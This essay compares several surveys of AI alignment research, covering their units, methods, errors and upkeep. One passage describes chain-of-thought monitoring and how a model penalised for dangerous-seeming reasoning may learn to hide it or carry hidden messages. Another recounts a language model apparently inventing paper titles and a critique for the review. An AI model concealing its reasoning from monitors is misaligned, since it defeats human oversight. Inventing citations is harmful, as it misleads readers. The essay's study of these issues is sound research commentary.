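Most of the rows don't measure the same thing from year to year, so they don't reliably show the very fast growth they suggest. The $700,050 covers two years and probably includes the earlier $145,000. The 14 outputs belong to a wider category that includes papers by people outside Timaeus, so they don't show that the group became more than three times as productive. An estimate of 10 to 50 FTE is compatible with no growth. The target case moved from pessimistic to worst case, although the theory of change stayed much the same.

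The less numerical parts are more reliable. The same four people (Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel) appear in all three editions, and the funders grew from Manifund alone to include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds. Someone who had heard of the idea in 2023 could use the index as Leech and Lynn intended, to find out that people were still working on it, who they were and what to read next.

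### Link counts and the next edition

The number of links in the whole index is also a poor measure of the field's growth. The index had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, which Arb Research says is because the team looked harder and the field grew. The team estimates that the field grows around 20% a year. At that rate, 200 links in 2023 would have become about 290 in 2025, so most of the increase probably comes from looking harder.

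Staffing estimates can also give the wrong trend. For training on human feedback and similar methods, the authors estimated about 1,000 FTE in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024, and more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025. AI companies are unlikely to have halved this work, and the authors much more likely changed their minds about whom to count.

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. Another could still come this year, since the last two both came out in the second half of December. One of the authors told a commenter that they were thinking of replacing the annual review with one that updates in real time, and would discuss it once they had recovered. They expect the field to outgrow a list made by hand at this level of detail, even with help from language models.

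## Where the two approaches disagree, and what the record shows

The table sets the surveys described so far side by side.

| | Larks | Hubinger | Larsen and Lifland | Shallow reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A year's alignment research, for donors | Complete plans for building safe advanced AI with machine learning | Technical alignment, with few academics | Technical AI safety, without policy |
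| Unit | Organisation | Plan | Mostly the organisation or lab | Agenda, with separate entries for some big labs |
| Taxonomy | By organisation, with informal subject tags | None, but the same four criteria for every plan | A plain list, with charts in an appendix | A tree of topics, with tags since 2024 |
| Method | Reading the year's papers and comparing them with budgets | Arguing through each plan | About 75 hours of work, then corrections | Mostly personal knowledge in 2023, with more searching each year since |
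| Judgement | Verdicts on papers and a donation decision | Each plan against each criterion | An author's opinion on nearly every approach | Little in the entries, but links to critiques |
| Upkeep | Yearly, 2016–2021 | One paper, 2020 | Edits until October 2022 | Yearly, 2023–2025 |

The last two columns cover much of the same work, so they are the easiest to compare.

### Judging the work or listing it

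One commenter on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* also wanted nearly its opposite, an extremely opinionated survey that would pick a single view of the field and describe every agenda from that view, in terms of its assumptions. The commenter thought alignment already had enough points of view but lacked convergence between them. Often it isn't clear whether two people disagree or are using different words for the same thing. Such a survey could help, but writing it would require a deep understanding of every agenda, and it would be too opinionated to become the standard reference.

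Critiquing every agenda would also take a very long time. Another commenter had written opinionated responses to other people's agendas about three times, and each took around 100 hours just to state the disagreement clearly, without resolving it. At that rate, critiques of the 70 or so agendas in the 2025 edition would take about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work for one person. Larsen and Lifland spent less time on their whole survey than this commenter spent on one agenda. Their opinions are closer to first reactions than to reviews, but they can still help someone decide what to read next.

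An index might also discourage people from writing anything deeper. One reader said they would have considered writing the opinionated survey if the shallow review hadn't existed. Someone replied that the two serve different purposes and that the reader shouldn't be put off. One remark is weak evidence of a wider effect, but the harm would be real if many people think this way.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* reports the harshest objection, from a commenter who said not to do the review at all because its sheer length fools people into believing there has been a lot of progress. The review rejects this view but warns readers that the list is an exercise in quantity and that they must consider whether the work actually helps. This only partly answers the objection, because the people most likely to be misled are newcomers who search for one entry and never read the editorial.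 Researchers could settle the question fairly cheaply by showing the index to half of a group of newcomers, then asking everyone in the group how close the field is to solving alignment.

Listing also takes judgement, such as deciding what counts as a critique, and a non-specialist with an hour or two per entry will sometimes get it wrong. The 2023 entry on Team Shard, with whom Leech had worked, calls the team's empirical work "really solid". The entry on davidad's plan for formally verified AI linked a comment by Nate Soares as a critique, although Soares had written that he was only trying to restate the idea. In 2024 a commenter called Satron asked the authors to remove Adam Gleave's critique of a related approach, objecting that it gave no concrete reasons. They kept the critique and put the objection in a footnote.

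Dated opinions are useful because readers can later compare them with what happened. In 2022 Larsen discussed Tamera Lanham's proposal to make a language model reason in writing, so that an overseer could check the reasoning for deception. He argued that because English isn't the ideal language for reasoning, reinforcement learning would push a model towards more efficient reasoning, possibly inside the network, that people would find much harder to oversee. He expected training on text prediction to push the model back towards English.

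Three years later, Arb Research listed several critiques of relying on written reasoning, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Both titles fit what Larsen feared, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is the cause. Pretraining, in which models mostly learn to predict text, might also play a part, although Larsen expected it to help. Researchers could test his explanation directly by giving copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning and comparing how readable their reasoning remains.

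The shallow reviewers' 2024 editorial similarly warned that language models could lose whatever safety properties they had, and mentioned the growing use of reinforcement learning and the partial faithfulness of written reasoning. The two approaches therefore differ less than their stated policies suggest, though Larsen put his worry in the entry itself, where readers looking up the agenda would find it.

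Even if Larsen was right about this, one good prediction wouldn't show that quick opinions are generally reliable. To test that, someone would have to score all of Larsen and Lifland's claims, including the wrong ones. Many of the claims are hard to score because they have no date or probability.

### Organisations or agendas

Vanessa Kosoy is trying to build a mathematical theory of agents that precisely defines what it means for an AI to be aligned with a person. Larsen and Lifland put this work under MIRI. Larsen explained the motivation by analogy with chess. Minimax, which finds the best move by searching through every possible continuation, is far too slow to use in full, but understanding it was a big step towards chess programs. Kosoy similarly wants to know how alignment could work with unlimited computing power before making the method efficient.

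An AI that is part of the world can't hold a perfect model of it, because the model would have to include itself. Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesianism, uses imprecise probabilities so an agent can reason with a model that leaves some things unspecified. One proposal built on it has the AI identify the agents that existed before it, discard any that are too powerful or too unlike humans, work out what the rest want, and pursue a combination of their goals.

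Larsen gave this type of theory less than a 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time, but was much more optimistic if AGI was further away than he expected. He also disliked its conclusion that the AI must value having more computations running even if some involve suffering. He still considered the theory by far the most promising direction if solving alignment requires a formal understanding of AI.

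The 2023 shallow review puts the same work under theory. The entry has a one-sentence summary, a theory of change, a staff estimate of two, three outputs, four funders and a link to a critique by Matolcsi. A team member supplied the staff estimate and the names of two funders in a comment, writing that the team didn't have three to six full-time employees. A funder would learn more from this entry, but someone deciding whether to study infra-Bayesianism would learn more from Larsen, unless they followed the link to the critique.

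The agenda was a better unit than the group for following the work over time. By the end of 2024 MIRI had turned to policy, and the 2024 edition listed its agent foundations team in the graveyard. Kosoy's entry continued, with an estimated staff of three in both 2024 and 2025 and several new funders. A survey organised by group would have had to move it. Larsen and Lifland could have done that, since they gave John Wentworth a row of his own, but only if they noticed that the work had continued after it ended at MIRI.

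Agendas are harder to follow when their names change. Larsen and Lifland described Lanham's idea of externalised reasoning oversight as roughly one person's summer project, though others were working on the approach. The 2023 shallow review lists it under Anthropic, with two people and two outputs. The 2024 review moved it to a list of agendas with no public outputs that year.

Arb Research's 2025 review includes an entry on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The entry lists 17 outputs, an estimated staff of 10 to 100, and funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it doesn't mention the idea's earlier name. A reader who searched for that name would probably conclude that the idea had died out, when in fact it was about to become popular.

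Even the 2024 edition covered more than it appeared to. It has a separate entry for a one-person project by Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed using one model to reason and another to write the final answer. He also proposed paraphrasing the reasoning so that its wording couldn't carry hidden messages.

The new names also hide a change of approach from readers who don't know that the three entries belong together. The 2023 entry suggests penalising a model for dangerous-seeming reasoning or discarding it. Kokotajlo's entry recommends leaving the reasoning unoptimised so that it stays informative. The 2025 entry warns that monitoring depends on optimisation pressure not obfuscating the reasoning. The difference is important because a model penalised for dangerous-seeming reasoning may learn to stop writing it down.

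Recording every change of name would help, but it can merge different ideas. In the 2023 graveyard, the entry for iterated amplification, the repeated training cycle behind one of Hubinger's plans, refers readers to recursive reward modelling. A commenter objected that these are separate proposals. Iterated amplification could eventually run without a human, whereas recursive reward modelling has a human judge the results with AI assistance. An author had replied that people rarely used the older name, but that is true of many ideas readers might still want to look up.

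Entries could give former names and a sentence on what changed. Someone could find out how much is being lost by trying to trace each of the 24 rows of the 2022 table into the 2025 edition without outside help.

### Personal knowledge or a systematic search

A commenter on the 2023 edition complained that its choice of projects reinforced the LessWrong bubble, and pointed to 16 academic projects funded by the US National Science Foundation with grants of $250,000 to $800,000. An author replied that only one of the researchers, Sharon Li, seemed to be doing anything relevant to AGI. The commenter, who had read the abstracts, thought most of the projects were potentially relevant. The 2024 edition has an entry on the programme, which granted $18 million that year. It isn't clear whether the comment or the authors' wider search led to the entry, but the author's first judgement had been too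 narrow for an index.

The much larger search in 2025 came with a different kind of error. AE Studio, a company that looks for promising but overlooked alignment ideas, has an entry called "The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach". A commenter from the company reported that Arb Research had listed three of its works with correct links but invented titles, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment". The entry also listed a critique that didn't seem to exist, with an obvious placeholder as its link. The commenter thought a language model had generated the false details and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

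Arb Research has corrected the entry in the post, which now gives the three real titles and no critique. According to its account of the methods, the team used language models for one simple task at a time, including sorting links, extracting details from papers and final formatting, and reviewed the results closely. When another reader asked how much AI had helped with the writing, an author said the team had written all of the review itself.

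This is hard to reconcile with the invented critique. A faulty extraction step might attach the wrong title to a correct link, but a nonexistent critique with a placeholder address looks more like something a model generated to fill an empty field. Whatever the cause, nobody on the team checked that entry closely enough.

At least one other entry has a similar problem. The 2025 review twice lists the same paper on inoculation prompting, which means asking for bad behaviour during training to reduce it later. One entry credits the paper to Nevan Wichers and colleagues and the other to Said Boulite and colleagues, so at least one of the credits is wrong.

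The more familiar error is leaving someone out. Steven Byrnes studies how the brain produces social instincts, in the hope of building something similar into AI. He was included in the 2022 survey and the 2023 shallow review but not in the 2024 edition, even though that edition started from the 2023 list. Byrnes mentioned this in a comment, where he also said that the authors couldn't cover everything, and they then restored his section.

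An invented title seems worse than an omission, because readers may repeat it. But in both cases the authors learned of the error from comments by the people concerned. This kind of correction protects well-connected researchers much better than academics who have never heard of the review.

Even careful copying from public sources can introduce errors. In 2023 a researcher found that the review credited them with a grant of about $68,000 that they hadn't received. The grant programme's software had apparently published the recommendation early, and the researcher later heard that a grant was on its way.

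An audit could compare the two methods better than these examples can. Someone could check the titles, authors and addresses of 100 random links from each edition, which would take about eight hours per edition at five minutes a link. To measure coverage, they could take a list of safety papers from a source the reviewers hadn't searched and count how many are missing. The examples support both searching widely and having a person check every finished entry against its sources.

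### Keeping a survey current

Larsen and Lifland stopped updating their survey after about six weeks, and the field keeps changing after each shallow review is published. Readers have repeatedly suggested sharing the work. One of the first comments on the 2023 edition proposed a community wiki, where researchers could approve the descriptions of their own work and everyone could help keep them current. The commenter recognized that the main difficulty is keeping out illegitimate entries, since people may not agree on how to decide, and suggested letting readers vote. But votes on LessWrong would partly measure how well its users know a project, which would again disadvantage outside academics.

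Another reader proposed a large shared document whose maintainers would accept nearly everything researchers said about their own topics and consider suggestions from others. Alternatively, each agenda could have its own document and owner, with a coordinator to remind owners and replace those who stopped responding. This second plan deals with neglect better than a wiki does, but it still needs a coordinator. The reader offered to help but wouldn't take responsibility for the project.

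LessWrong already had wiki pages that anyone could edit. Someone who appeared to work on the site said it was unclear how to make more general pages visible or draw attention to them. The organisers of AI Plans replied that their site already collected agendas and invited criticism of them. The shallow review had listed AI Plans, with the comment "mostly irrelevant", among earlier overviews.

In 2024 a reader suggested a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code and tracking changes to it, so that researchers could submit changes to their own entries and everyone could see the history. A year later Arb Research published its data and code there, but still asked readers to send corrections through comments. Publishing the files makes it easier for someone else to take over the work, which is useful even if few researchers would edit them.

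Open editing also lets people promote themselves. One 2023 commenter warned that updates to the map were now "subject to optimization pressure", meaning that people have reasons to influence what it shows. In the comments on the 2024 edition, a reader with no funding asked for a place in the spreadsheet, and another proposed adding a category of agenda based on an article. These requests are reasonable, but an open survey would receive many like them and need someone to turn requests down.

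Researchers sometimes criticize their own work, however. For the entry on Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld's game theory work, the group itself submitted a critique saying that its theory of change is "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI".

Opinions would be harder to keep in a shared survey. Larsen wrote that OpenAI's dominant effect was to advance AI capabilities, which he considered really bad, and OpenAI would be unlikely to leave that in an entry it controlled. Researchers could instead maintain the facts about their own work, while outsiders added signed and dated opinions that the researchers couldn't remove. A year-long trial with a dozen agendas would show whether people keep their entries accurate without being paid, or whether a survey like this always needs a paid maintainer.
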